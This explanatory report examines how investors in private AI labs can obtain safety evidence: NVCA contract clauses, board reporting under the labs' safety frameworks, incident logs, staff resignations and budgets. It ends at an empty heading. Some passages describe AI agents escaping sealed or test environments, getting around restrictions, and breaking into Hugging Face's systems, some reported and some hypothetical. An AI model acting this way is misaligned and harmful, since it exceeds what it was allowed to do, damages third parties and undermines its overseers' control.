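# Information rights of investors in private AI labs

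## How investors in private AI labs get information

Investors in a private company, one whose shares do not trade on a stock exchange, can learn about its internal affairs only as far as their contracts and company law allow. Those contracts mostly cover revenue, spending and share ownership, which is usually enough for investors in an ordinary startup. Investors in an AI lab, a company that develops large AI models, may also want to know whether its models are safe. The lab holds the records that would help answer that question, but the reporting clauses of the standard US investment contract do not mention them.

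The term safety evidence covers three kinds of record. Model testing results show what a model did when the lab or an outside tester checked it for dangerous abilities or bad behavior, such as how often it gave usable help when asked how to grow a pathogen, with its safeguards on and off. Incident logs are dated entries about things that went wrong in testing or in use. An entry might record that an AI agent reached the open internet from a computer that staff had meant to seal off, along with the time an engineer noticed and what the engineer did next. Internal safety disagreements are written records of disputes among staff or leaders, such as a researcher's message objecting to a release date because the tests are unfinished, and the manager's reply.

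Labs publish summaries of their testing when they release a model. But the lab chooses what to include, and an investor can learn no more from the summary than any member of the public can.

### What a private company has to disclose

US securities law puts its heaviest disclosure duties on listed companies, which file public annual and quarterly reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator. Space Daily's *SpaceX raises a record $75 billion in its Nasdaq debut* (2026) identified a public balance sheet and quarterly disclosure as the changes that listing brought to SpaceX, which had been private for 24 years.

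A private company can raise money without making the disclosures required of public companies if it sells its shares to accredited investors, institutions and individuals who pass tests of wealth, income or expertise. This exemption is based on the assumption that such buyers can ask for the information they need and decline to invest if they don't get it. The company must not deceive them, but it does not have to volunteer much information.

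A private company can grow very large, with many people's money in it, without having to report regularly to the public. According to *Founder Cheatsheet* (Mancero, 2022), an unlisted company must start reporting to the SEC when it has more than $10 million in total assets and a class of shares with at least 2,000 holders of record, or at least 500 who are not accredited investors. A large AI lab easily passes the asset test, so whether it must report depends on its number of holders. Holders of record are the names on the company's own share register, where a fund that pools money from several hundred people normally appears as one name.

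### Financing rounds and preferred stock

Private companies raise money in rounds, usually with names such as Series A and Series B. In each round, the company negotiates a price and terms with a lead investor, and other investors join. The company then issues new preferred shares in exchange for cash or the cancellation of debt (Tidgewell and Pethick, 2025, *Understanding the NVCA Stock Purchase Agreement*).

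Preferred stock differs from the common stock that founders and employees hold mainly in what its holders receive when the company is sold or closes down. Suppose an investor pays $100 million for preferred shares that amount to 10% of a company, and no one else holds preferred stock. If the company later sells for $400 million, a 10% share would be worth only $40 million, so the investor takes its $100 million back before the common stockholders receive anything. If the company sells for $5 billion, the investor converts its preferred shares into common stock and receives $500 million.

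Contractual information rights usually come with preferred stock. The standard contract gives the main reporting rights to investors who hold more than a set number of shares, counting preferred shares as the common stock they would convert into. Employees who hold common stock are normally not parties to that contract.

### The financing documents

A round produces a set of documents that refer to one another:

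- The stock purchase agreement carries out the sale. It sets the price, the closing date and the conditions, and it contains the company's statements of fact about itself at that date. According to NVCA (2024), it generally leaves both the features of the stock and the parties' later relations to other documents.
- The charter, formally the certificate of incorporation, creates the classes of stock and ranks them for payment. It also contains the protective provisions, a list of actions that the company may not take without the consent of preferred stockholders.
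- The investors' rights agreement governs the relationship after the sale. It holds the rights to receive financial reports and to inspect records, alongside rights to buy into later rounds and to have shares registered for public sale.
- The voting agreement commits stockholders to vote for an agreed set of directors. In the model version from NVCA (2025), common stockholders elect some directors and all stockholders voting together elect the balance; preferred stockholders usually have seats of their own as well.
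- The right of first refusal and co-sale agreement restricts resale by founders, and has little bearing on information.
- A side letter gives one investor rights that the others do not have.

Mancero notes that some companies prefer to put observer rights (the right to send a non-voting representative to board meetings) in a side letter, partly so that other investors do not ask for the same. An investor who reads only the main agreement can therefore be unaware of the best access that any investor has to the company.

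According to the law firm Gesmer, the charter is the only standard document that the company files with a government agency. Outsiders can therefore get a copy of a lab's charter and read which decisions need investors' consent. The investors' rights agreement, which sets out what information investors get, stays private unless the company releases it or it becomes public in a court case.

Most US rounds start from the same templates. The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), the US venture capital trade body, publishes model forms for all of these documents except the side letter, which by its nature varies. The forms are free, and NVCA (2025) announced the latest revision of five of them on October 2, 2025. The association's *Model Legal Documents* page includes avoiding bias toward either side among the forms' aims. The footnotes give advice to both sides and label an optional clause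 "pro-investor". The law firm Foley, in *Breaking Down the October 2, 2025 NVCA Updates* (2025), calls the forms the industry benchmark and says companies commonly use them as the starting point for their own documents.

The forms are only a starting point, so although they are good evidence of what is normal, they are weak evidence of what any particular lab signed. They are full of blanks and bracketed options, including the number of shares an investor needs to receive reports. They also suit startups of ordinary size. A lab with investors competing to put in billions of dollars has the bargaining power to give less information than the forms call for, and an investor putting in billions may have the power to get more.

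### Stockholders, directors and officers

The NVCA forms are written for Delaware corporations, and Delaware law divides the work of a corporation among stockholders, directors and officers. Stockholders elect the directors and vote on a few large matters, such as a merger or a change to the charter, but they do not run the company and have no general right to know what goes on in it. Directors, acting together as the board, oversee the company's business and choose the officers. Directors owe duties to the corporation and its stockholders, and the law gives them wide access to company records to carry out those duties. Officers, such as the chief executive and the chief financial officer, manage the company from day to day.

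One person can be a stockholder, a director and an officer at once, as founders often are. An investor that is only a stockholder is in the weakest position of the three to learn about safety. The people who test models and write up incidents work under the officers. A test result normally reaches a stockholder only if someone passes it up to an officer, the officer takes it to the board, and the board or the company sends it on. The result can stop at any of those points without anyone breaking a rule.

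Some labs are public benefit corporations, a legal form that changes the directors' duties. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit corporation whose charter names a public benefit. Its directors must balance that benefit against the stockholders' financial interests and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. Anthropic is one example, and it used its legal name, "Anthropic, PBC", when it announced its plans for a stock market listing (Anthropic, 2026).

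Being a public benefit corporation makes a lab only slightly more open. Delaware requires these companies to send stockholders a statement, at least every two years, on how they have promoted their stated benefit and the interests of the people they affect. The company writes the statement, and the statute does not require an outside check. Directors also have a duty to balance these interests with stockholders' financial interests. In a private company, only stockholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can sue to enforce that duty, and at a valuation of $1 trillion, that stake would be worth $20 billion.

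### Rights to receive, to inspect and to approve

Investors' rights to information come in three forms, and they differ in who has to act first.

An information right obliges the company to send stated documents on a schedule. NVCA's *Investors' Rights Agreement* (2025) lists annual and quarterly financial statements, a count of the company's shares and the annual budget, with monthly statements as an option. The investor does not need to know what to ask for, but the right covers only the documents on the list. An observer right is similar but broader, because the observer receives the papers that go to the board.

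An investor with an inspection right has to ask for the information. Under the NVCA form, a large enough investor may visit the company, examine its "books of account and records" and talk to its officers, at the investor's own expense. That wording could cover a lot, but the same clause lets the company refuse anything it reasonably and in good faith considers a trade secret or confidential. A lab would probably describe most safety evidence that way. Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law also gives stockholders an inspection right, but the NVCA form has investors waive it until the company goes public. According to Mancero, investors and companies rarely negotiate over the contractual inspection right. If so, many startups will have signed something close to the standard text.

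Approval rights let investors block a decision. The main example is the protective provisions in the charter. Built In's *Founders' Cheatsheet* describes an action taken without the required approval as void from the start. The list of protected decisions tends to grow as a company raises more money. The law firm Nixon Peabody says certain steps may also need the consent of the directors elected by preferred stockholders, such as taking on large debts, changing the company's main business or entering strategic partnerships.

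An approval right gives an investor leverage to get information, although it does not entitle the investor to any documents. A company that needs an investor's consent has a reason to answer that investor's questions. This leverage may be more useful than an inspection clause with a wide exception for confidential material, but it works only when the company wants to do something that requires approval. Such actions usually include creating new classes of stock and selling the company, but not releasing a new model.

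### Where OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI stand

The three labs were all private until 2026, and as of early December 2026 only one of them still is.

- OpenAI is private and raising money: EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* reported on December 1 that it was seeking up to $20 billion at a target valuation of $1.25 trillion.
- Anthropic is listed, and has traded on the Nasdaq exchange since November 19, 2026, after an initial public offering (IPO, a company's first sale of shares to the public) that raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history*.
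- xAI merged with the rocket company SpaceX, as Ruwitch (2026) noted in *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO*, and SpaceX has traded on Nasdaq since June 12, 2026.

Going public normally ends the rights described above. In the NVCA form, the information, inspection and observer rights all stop immediately before the IPO closes. According to a footnote, the company will then have to limit what it gives investors to what it files with the SEC. An early backer with a large stake then gets the same reports as any other shareholder, unless it has a board seat or a separate agreement. Those reports focus on finances and on risks that matter to the share price, so it is not clear that a listing would give investors more evidence about safety.

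OpenAI's investors still have the information rights they negotiated while it was private, though perhaps not for long. The company filed confidentially for an IPO in June, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. Its president, Greg Brockman, said in November that it expected to be ready in 2027, according to Kitson's *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (2026). Until the IPO, investors OpenAI wants to raise money from can still try to negotiate better information rights.

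At Anthropic and xAI, these rights are now mainly of historical interest, but they help show what early investors could have known while the labs were private and already building and releasing powerful models. The agreement an investor signed at the time determined whether it could have seen a worrying test result or only the quarterly accounts.

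## Where labs keep safety evidence and what reaches the board

Board observers receive only papers that have gone to the board, and Delaware's inspection statute covers a short list of formal documents, including board minutes and materials. Neither right is likely to give an investor a test result that never left the research team. An investor who wants to learn about safety therefore needs to know what the lab writes down, who keeps it, and whether it goes to the directors.

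OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each publish a safety framework, a policy on how the company tests models and decides whether to release them. These frameworks are the best public guide to where the companies keep their safety records. But the companies can rewrite the frameworks, which describe what staff should do rather than what they did.

### Model testing results

Before OpenAI releases a model, staff run automated tests for abilities that could lead to severe harm in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires a Capabilities Report on the results, including anything that should affect how a reader interprets them. If a model crosses a danger threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report on how the harm could happen, how well the protections work and how much risk remains.

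Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel whose members OpenAI's leadership appoints for one-year terms. The panel can ask for deeper testing, such as trials by outside experts, and recommends whether to release the model, but it cannot stop a release. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can do so without the panel's participation. OpenAI commits to documenting the reports the panel receives and the panel's decision and reasoning, so most major releases should leave a written record.

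The board has strong powers over this process but no routine vote. Its Safety and Security Committee gets "visibility into processes" and can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse decisions. OpenAI (2025) added in a February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments that the committee can delay a release until the company resolves safety concerns. The framework does not list the Capabilities Report among the papers the committee receives automatically, so a director could have the authority to stop a release without having seen the full report.

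OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion policy for meeting legal requirements, places the committee on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Investors own shares in the company, not in the foundation, so a contract that gives them the company's board papers might not cover what the foundation's committee reads.

OpenAI's handling of Astra, a model with strong hacking abilities, illustrates how much of the process outsiders can follow. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities, the highest danger level in its framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated September 1, confirmed the rating, disclosed that the company had delayed parts of the model's development, and judged the safeguards good enough for release. The post reports many test results but does not mention the board or the Safety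 Advisory Group. A reader cannot tell whether the directors saw either internal report or learned of the rating before the public did.

Around the start of October, OpenAI shelved an Astra launch after the model failed the company's own safety tests, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing another version of its safety framework.

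Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sends more to the board. Under the version that took effect on July 8, the company produces a Risk Report every three to six months. Staff experts draft it and collect criticism from colleagues. The report contains test results for each model it covers, the protections in place, an estimate of the remaining risk, and the company's reasons for thinking the benefits justify that risk.

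The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, approve the report and decide on development and release. They must then promptly share their decision, the report and the internal criticism with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects a majority of Anthropic's directors. The directors and trustees therefore usually learn of decisions only after the two officers make them.

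The board and the Trust do have to approve a Risk Report when a "marginal risk" argument plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. The argument is that Anthropic's models add relatively little danger because other developers' models pose similar risks. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis of an earlier version, describes the trigger as a decision "partly based on" such an argument, which is easier to meet than the current wording. The policy does not name who judges whether the argument plays a major role. Presumably the two officers do, and if they decide it doesn't, they can go ahead without a vote.

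The board could also receive the full internal account of a model months after customers start using it, because Anthropic does not write a Risk Report for every new model. When it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed, it publishes a separate analysis, but its duty to notify the board applies only to Risk Reports. The Trust may hear sooner, because in April 2026 Anthropic (2026) made regular briefings for the Trust a formal requirement and let it request outside reviews.

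Anthropic also shares the unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees. These employees can read more about the company's risks than an investor with billions of dollars in its stock, unless that investor has a director on the board or negotiated a special information right.

xAI commits to much less. Under the framework that took effect on June 30, 2026, xAI (2026) carries out a full risk assessment of its most advanced models at least once a year and evaluates models before releasing them to the public. On records, the framework requires only that the company document the results. It does not name a report, a recipient or the person who decides whether a risk is acceptable. The short governance section does not mention a board or a committee. An August 2025 version, which xAI (2025) called its Risk Management Framework, was also loosely worded, with thresholds and procedures that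 the company "may utilize".

xAI may well write detailed internal reports, but its framework gives an investor no document to ask for by name. The company that issued the framework is xAI LLC, and a limited liability company does not need to have a board. The directors who matter are probably those of SpaceX, whose filing for its stock market listing covered xAI's business and legal risks, as Swift reported in *SpaceX US securities filing reveals xAI details, insight into AI regulatory risks* (2026).

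### What system cards contain and leave out

A system card is a document that a lab publishes with a new model to describe its tests and safeguards. For major releases, OpenAI's framework calls for the company to publish the scope of the testing, the results in each danger area and the reasons for the release decision. For the more dangerous models, the company also has to describe the safeguards. It may summarize or redact any of this to protect safety or intellectual property.

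Anthropic's Risk Reports overlap with its system cards, and the company publishes a redacted version of each report. Its grounds for redaction include trade secrets and other confidential business information. It acknowledges each redaction and tries to give a brief reason.

The published results are mostly totals and averages. In its September post, for example, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, up from 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures do not show which requests succeeded, how dangerous the answers were, or how earlier versions of Astra did on the same tests. The testing staff should have records of all three.

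Internal reports can also include flaws in the tests themselves. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and disclosed that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Without them, a model can look safer than it is, although Anthropic thought the risk of a substantial error was low. The company noted that it had disclosed the problem in its internal Capability Report. An investor with a right to that report could have learned of the problem before the company published its review.

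System cards are also a poor place to look for internal disagreements. OpenAI has to publish its reasoning for a release, but the framework does not require it to publish the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation or any staff objections. Anthropic's list of contents for Risk Reports does not include the internal criticism that goes to the board with them. A card may describe incidents from testing, but the lab chooses which ones to include.

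California's frontier AI law and the EU's AI Act require labs to report some of this information to the public and to government agencies, but neither law gives investors private access to it.

Outside grades can help an investor compare labs and decide which to question hardest, but they don't replace the lab's own records. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and put OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because OpenAI runs a broader set of tests. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and got a failing grade.

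### Incident logs

A possible safety incident at OpenAI may first appear as an automated alert, a message from an employee or a complaint from a user. Staff then follow an internal document, the AI Safety Incident Response Plan, to decide whether the event counts as a safety incident, how severe it is and which teams to notify. Response teams investigate the cause and the extent of the damage, then write a retrospective "if needed". The process includes a step for reporting incidents to the authorities, but none for reporting them to the board.

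Directors would surely hear about a big incident, but probably through a briefing or summary, while the dated log stays with the response team. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, which would be hard to keep from a board.

Small incidents are harder to trace. Suppose a model tries to get around a restriction in five tests, and each time an engineer blocks it and logs the event as too minor to count as an incident. No single entry would justify a board paper. An investor might learn more from the five entries together than from a polished account of one large failure, but someone at the lab would have to notice the pattern and report it.

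Anthropic's clearest route for getting safety evidence to its board covers breaches of its own policy. Staff can report a possible breach anonymously or under their own names, and the company must investigate and document its findings. The board gets quarterly updates on these reports, including unfounded ones, and prompt notice of any confirmed breach that poses a material safety risk. This could be valuable evidence for anyone with access to board papers. But the route does not cover cases where a model behaves badly in a test and nobody has broken the policy.

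Anthropic says on its voluntary commitments page that it has a separate emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services. It also plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development work and have AI search them for problems, as one of its safeguards for models that can automate AI research. Directors could not read logs on that scale, so they would depend on a summary. An investor with access to board papers would see only that summary.

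At xAI, designated "risk owners" monitor for serious incidents, and the company investigates those it finds. It "may" carry out a post-mortem, a written review of what went wrong, so an incident could end without one. xAI's framework requires the company to give authorities a copy of the incident report when the law makes an incident reportable, so an investor can be fairly confident that a document exists for those incidents.

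### Internal safety disagreements

Records of disagreements are the least orderly. A researcher might object to a release in a chat message, a comment on a draft report or a meeting without minutes. Formal channels capture only some of these objections, mainly those that someone is willing to file as a complaint.

Any OpenAI employee can raise concerns about possible violations of the Preparedness Framework, and the company commits to tracking and investigating them. Employees can also ask for a summary of the test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. The framework doesn't require their objections to go to the board. Anthropic does better, because it sends the internal criticism of each Risk Report to the directors and trustees along with the report. Complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer must also go to at least one board member. xAI's framework mentions "employee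 escalation" only as a way to learn about incidents.

The history of OpenAI's board shows that even directors can be badly informed. The board removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and he returned within days. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted for the removal, said on *The TED AI Show* in May 2024 that the board had learned from Twitter about ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. She also said that on several occasions Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes.

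The Atlantic published a similar account in 2025, after its reporter interviewed more than 90 current and former OpenAI employees. According to Slashdot's summary of the article, *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, the board had found that Altman "had not been forthcoming with them about a range of issues". One was a breach of the rules of the Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed models before release.

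The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed Sam Altman's removal for OpenAI, concluded in March 2024 that it did not arise from concerns about product safety. But that conclusion is about the directors' motives, and they could have lacked safety information even if they acted for other reasons. The removal also predates OpenAI's current framework. Any investor who relies on board papers still risks missing safety information, however, because management prepares most of those papers.

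### Resignations and what they reveal

Two resignations in autumn 2026 made disputes about safety public. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to that month's Center for AI Safety newsletter. David Robinson left OpenAI and explained why in an October 3 essay in The Atlantic. He had worked there for three and a half years and wrote the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

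Robinson's main complaint was that OpenAI was moving too fast from one launch to the next, without enough care. He argued that its method of finding problems through use guaranteed "periodic failures" that were growing in scale. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quoted the essay's harshest phrase in its title. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research systems, working more with outside testers and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

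These cases fit a pattern in which the public learns of a dispute when someone leaves:

- In May 2024, Jan Leike resigned as OpenAI's head of alignment, the work of making models behave as intended, and accused the company of putting "shiny products" ahead of safety, as Goldman and Kahn reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (2024).
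- In February 2026, Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned with a letter about how hard it was to let "our values govern our actions". Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) called the letter cryptic.
- The same week, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired a safety executive who opposed a plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT. OpenAI gave sex discrimination against a colleague as the reason, which the executive called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*.

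Many of the disputes that have become public came out through departures. That doesn't mean most disputes end that way, because nobody outside the labs can count the objections that managers accepted or staff dropped, and those may be far more common. Some people also speak up without leaving. Constantin noted that staff at several labs had warned of catastrophic risks in the weeks before Robinson's essay. Gizmodo listed several safety leaders who had left OpenAI by July 2026, but they may not all have left in protest.

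The risk to employees is a plausible reason for the pattern. Those who criticize a release in public put their jobs at risk, and those who share internal records take a bigger risk. OpenAI reportedly dismissed three safety researchers over alleged mishandling of sensitive information, according to Bot Mutiny, which found no reported link between the dismissals and Robinson's departure. Anthropic has promised not to use non-disparagement clauses (contract terms that forbid criticism of the company) to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns. That promise makes it easier for them to speak, but it does not make confidential documents available.

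Resignations give investors late and incomplete information. Robinson's essay, for example, appeared after 12 launches. Public resignation statements give the person's overall judgment and perhaps a few examples, but rarely the original objection or the manager's answer. They can still help investors ask better questions, such as whether anyone objected in writing to a particular release and whether the board saw the objection.

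### Which evidence becomes a board paper

The table applies the labs' published frameworks to each kind of safety evidence. Management can always give the board more than the rules require.

| Safety evidence | Usual form | Holder | Does it normally become a board paper? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing results | Raw test data, plus a summary such as OpenAI's Capabilities Report or Anthropic's Risk Report | Testing staff hold the data. The summary goes to the Safety Advisory Group at OpenAI, and to the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer at Anthropic. xAI names no recipient. | Anthropic: yes, in the Risk Report, usually after the decision. OpenAI: not automatically, but the board's committee can demand it. xAI: no published rule. |
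| Incident logs | Alerts, dated entries and investigation notes, sometimes with a retrospective | Response teams at OpenAI, risk owners and investigators at xAI, and safety and compliance staff at Anthropic | Rarely in full. Anthropic's board gets quarterly updates on reported policy breaches. OpenAI and xAI have no published rule for sending logs to a board. |
| Internal safety disagreements | Chat messages, comments on drafts and formal complaints | The people involved, their managers and whoever handles complaints | Rarely. Anthropic's board gets the internal criticism of Risk Reports. OpenAI and xAI have no published rule for sending staff objections to a board. |

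## What the standard contract lets an investor see

Most safety evidence stays with the staff who produce it, so an investor without a board seat must rely mainly on two clauses of the investors' rights agreement. In NVCA's October 2025 form, section 3.1 lists the documents the company must send, and section 3.2 lets an investor examine records and question officers. Both clauses cover only Major Investors, who hold at least the number of shares the parties write into the form.

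### The documents and their deadlines

Section 3.1 is a list of accounting documents:

- Annual financial statements are due within 180 days after the year ends. They cover what the company owns and owes, its revenue and costs, its cash flows and its stockholders' equity. The parties can add an audit, and a comparison with the budget and the previous year that explains any material differences.
- Quarterly statements are due within 45 days after the quarter ends. They are unaudited, and the company can leave out some of the explanatory notes that accounting rules would otherwise require.
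- A count of shares and options is due on the same quarterly schedule. It lets investors work out what percentage of the company they own.
- Monthly statements, an optional item, are due within 30 days after the month ends.
- The annual budget is due "as soon as practicable".

The budget includes a business plan for the coming year, so it is the document on this list most likely to describe what the company intends to do. Management drafts the budget, the board can revise it and must approve it, and the company then sends investors the approved version. Section 3.1 does not give investors a vote, a copy of the draft or an account of what the board changed. An investor with a director on the board may have more influence. Morrison Foerster's *Looking Beyond Silicon Valley* (2025), a law firm's comparison of deal terms in nine markets, lists the annual budget among the matters for which the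 US forms can optionally require approval from directors elected by preferred stockholders.

The company can also stop sending these documents while it prepares to go public, if it reasonably concludes that SEC rules require it to. The pause can start 30 to 60 days before the company expects to file its registration statement, and it lasts as long as the company is actively pursuing the offering. If OpenAI's contract follows the form, its confidential filing in June could have triggered such a pause.

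### When an incident would show up

Suppose a lab's financial year ends on December 31. On January 5, 2027, one of its AI agents escapes from a test environment and breaks into another company's computers. The lab hires investigators and lawyers, takes a product offline for a week, and on January 20 receives a letter threatening a lawsuit. The table shows when each document is due.

| Deadline | Document | Possible trace of the incident |
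|---|---|---|
| February 14, 2027 | Statements for the last quarter of 2026 | None, because the quarter ended before the incident |
| March 2, 2027 | January statements, if the investor negotiated monthly reports | Higher legal and consulting costs, or lower revenue |
| May 15, 2027 | Statements for the first quarter of 2027 | The same costs over three months, perhaps with a reserve for the lawsuit |
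| June 29, 2027 | Annual statements for 2026 | Possibly a note about an event after the year ended |
| No fixed date, probably around the end of 2027 | Budget for 2028 | More money for lawyers, insurance or security |
| June 28, 2028 | Annual statements for 2027 | The full year's costs, and perhaps a note on the lawsuit |

An investor with monthly reports might see the first trace of the incident eight weeks after it happened. An investor without them could wait more than four months. The 2027 budget would probably not help, since the form's optional deadline for preparing it is 30 days before the year begins. But according to a footnote, boards often see the budget only after the year has started, and a board that approved it in February could have included the cost of the incident.

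Legal costs would probably appear first, but as part of a larger total. A reserve, money a company sets aside in its accounts for an expected loss, usually appears later. US accounting rules require one only when a loss is probable and the company can reasonably estimate it, and a threatening letter rarely meets that test. Lost revenue is the hardest to spot. If sales are growing quickly, a week without one product may only slow that growth slightly.

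A famous incident can have little effect on a company's accounts. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cited experts who thought OpenAI had probably spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Even $15 million is less than 0.1% of the $20 billion that OpenAI was seeking from investors by December. The break-in had other costs, but an investor who saw only the totals would have had little chance of noticing the computing cost.

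The annual statements for 2026 could be more informative than any of the 2027 figures. Accounting rules require a note about an event after year-end if the accounts would be misleading without it. For a very serious incident, that note might be the first description in words that an investor receives. It could also come early, since companies typically deliver annual statements within 90 to 120 days of year-end, according to Nixon Peabody, which here means between March 31 and April 30. But management first decides whether the incident is serious enough to require a note, and most incidents would not be.

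Financial statements record costs, but some of the most worrying safety evidence concerns harm that has not happened yet. A near miss may therefore never appear in the statements. If an engineer stops an AI agent before it escapes, the lab has no lawsuit to pay for and no customers to compensate. The same is true of a test in which a model gives usable help with a biological weapon.

### What a budget shows about safety spending

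An investor may not be able to tell from the budget how much the lab spends on safety. The form requires monthly figures but no separate line for safety, and the costs could fall under salaries, computing, security and legal fees.

Computing costs are especially hard to separate by purpose. In August 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reported on a new system that OpenAI uses to monitor its riskiest work. The system adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, and OpenAI says it will not bill customers for the monitoring. If that work would otherwise cost $500 million a year, monitoring would add $100 million, and the accounts would show $600 million of computing. An investor could not tell from that total whether the extra $100 million went to monitoring or to training larger models.

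Some safety measures may not raise spending. For example, a training pause like OpenAI's two-week one may hardly change a company's costs if it has already paid for its chips or moves them to other work.

A line labeled "safety" would help only if the lab had also defined what it covered. OpenAI's best-known spending promise shows the problem. In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is the computing power needed to train and run models.

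OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024. Six people familiar with the team's work all said it had never received anything close to 20% of the company's computing power (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). OpenAI reassessed compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could request extra "flex" capacity in between, but the sources said company leaders routinely turned down the team's requests. Saunders (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, told the US Senate in September 2024 that the team's leaders and many key researchers had resigned "after struggling to get the resources they needed". According to Tech Brew, a New Yorker investigation later put the team's share at about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

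OpenAI disputes that it broke the promise. In 2024 five US senators wrote to the company about its safety practices and asked what percentage of its computing resources was going to safety if the figure was not 20% (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, *Letter to OpenAI*). OpenAI replied that it would continue to keep its promise of 20% for safety-related research over multiple years, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). It also wrote that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team.

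The original announcement partly supports that reading, because OpenAI expected "many teams to contribute". But OpenAI promised the compute for aligning superintelligent systems, and described the new team's work as additional to existing efforts to make products such as ChatGPT safer. Counting all safety research toward the 20% therefore seems to make the promise easier to meet than it was in the announcement.

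The schedule was just as unclear. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it would get 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. Under the last schedule, a share of 1% to 2% in the first year would have been on track. The promised amount was also a fixed share of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so it would become a smaller part of the total as the company bought more chips.

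An investor could not have settled any of this from the approved budget. Refusing a flex request moves chips from one team to another without changing what the company spends, so the computing total would have been the same whether the team received 20% or 1%. An investor would have had to use the inspection right to see the useful records, which were the quarterly allocations and the refused requests.

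### What an investor can inspect

Section 3.2 lets a Major Investor visit the company, look through its "books of account and records" and question its officers, all during business hours. The request must be reasonable and relate to monitoring the investment or making decisions about it. A request for safety information should usually pass that test, since a serious accident could lead to lawsuits, lost customers or a delayed release.

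A site visit to an office or data center does not show an investor how a model behaved in testing. If the lab rents its computing power, the data center may also belong to someone else.

An investor may learn more from conversations with the company's officers. The investor can ask the chief executive whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, or ask the chief financial officer whether any incident has led to a legal claim. An officer can decline to answer, but a false answer to an investor who is deciding whether to buy more shares could amount to fraud. The right covers only officers, though, and the people who know most, such as the researcher who ran a test or objected to a release, usually aren't officers.

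The meaning of "records" is open to argument. An investor would say it covers company records of any kind, especially since the same sentence lets the investor discuss the company's "affairs" as well as its finances. The company would say "books of account and records" means accounting records. If the company is right, the investor has no right to inspect a Capabilities Report, even if the report is not confidential.

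Even on the broad reading, the right has two main limits. The first is that the company does not have to create new information or materials. If test results for 40 versions of a model are in 40 files, the investor can ask for the files but not for a table comparing them. If nobody wrote a review after an incident, the company does not have to write one now. An investor should therefore ask for documents it has good reason to think exist, and a lab's published safety framework is a good place to find their names.

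The second limit, which matters more, is that the company can refuse to show trade secrets or confidential information. It can also withhold privileged communications with its lawyers. The form requires the company to judge confidentiality "reasonably" and "in good faith", which are separate tests. The company must honestly believe that the information is confidential, and that belief must be reasonable. A company that refuses every request without looking at the documents could fail either test.

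The investor's best reply is that this exception, read literally, would leave almost nothing to inspect, since even a private company's ledgers are confidential. In section 3.5, investors also promise to keep the company's confidential information secret, which would be odd if they were never going to receive any. Courts generally try to avoid readings that make part of a contract pointless. On this view, the exception covers only information so sensitive that a promise of secrecy is not enough protection.

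The company can answer that the board observer clause in the same form lets it withhold "highly confidential information", whereas the inspection clause lets it withhold "confidential information". The drafters could have used the narrower exception in the inspection clause but did not. The company might add that its ledgers could still be open to inspection, because it has no good reason to hide them from an investor who already receives its accounts. The company's argument seems stronger, at least for technical documents, although a court might not accept it for every record.

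### Asking for safety evidence

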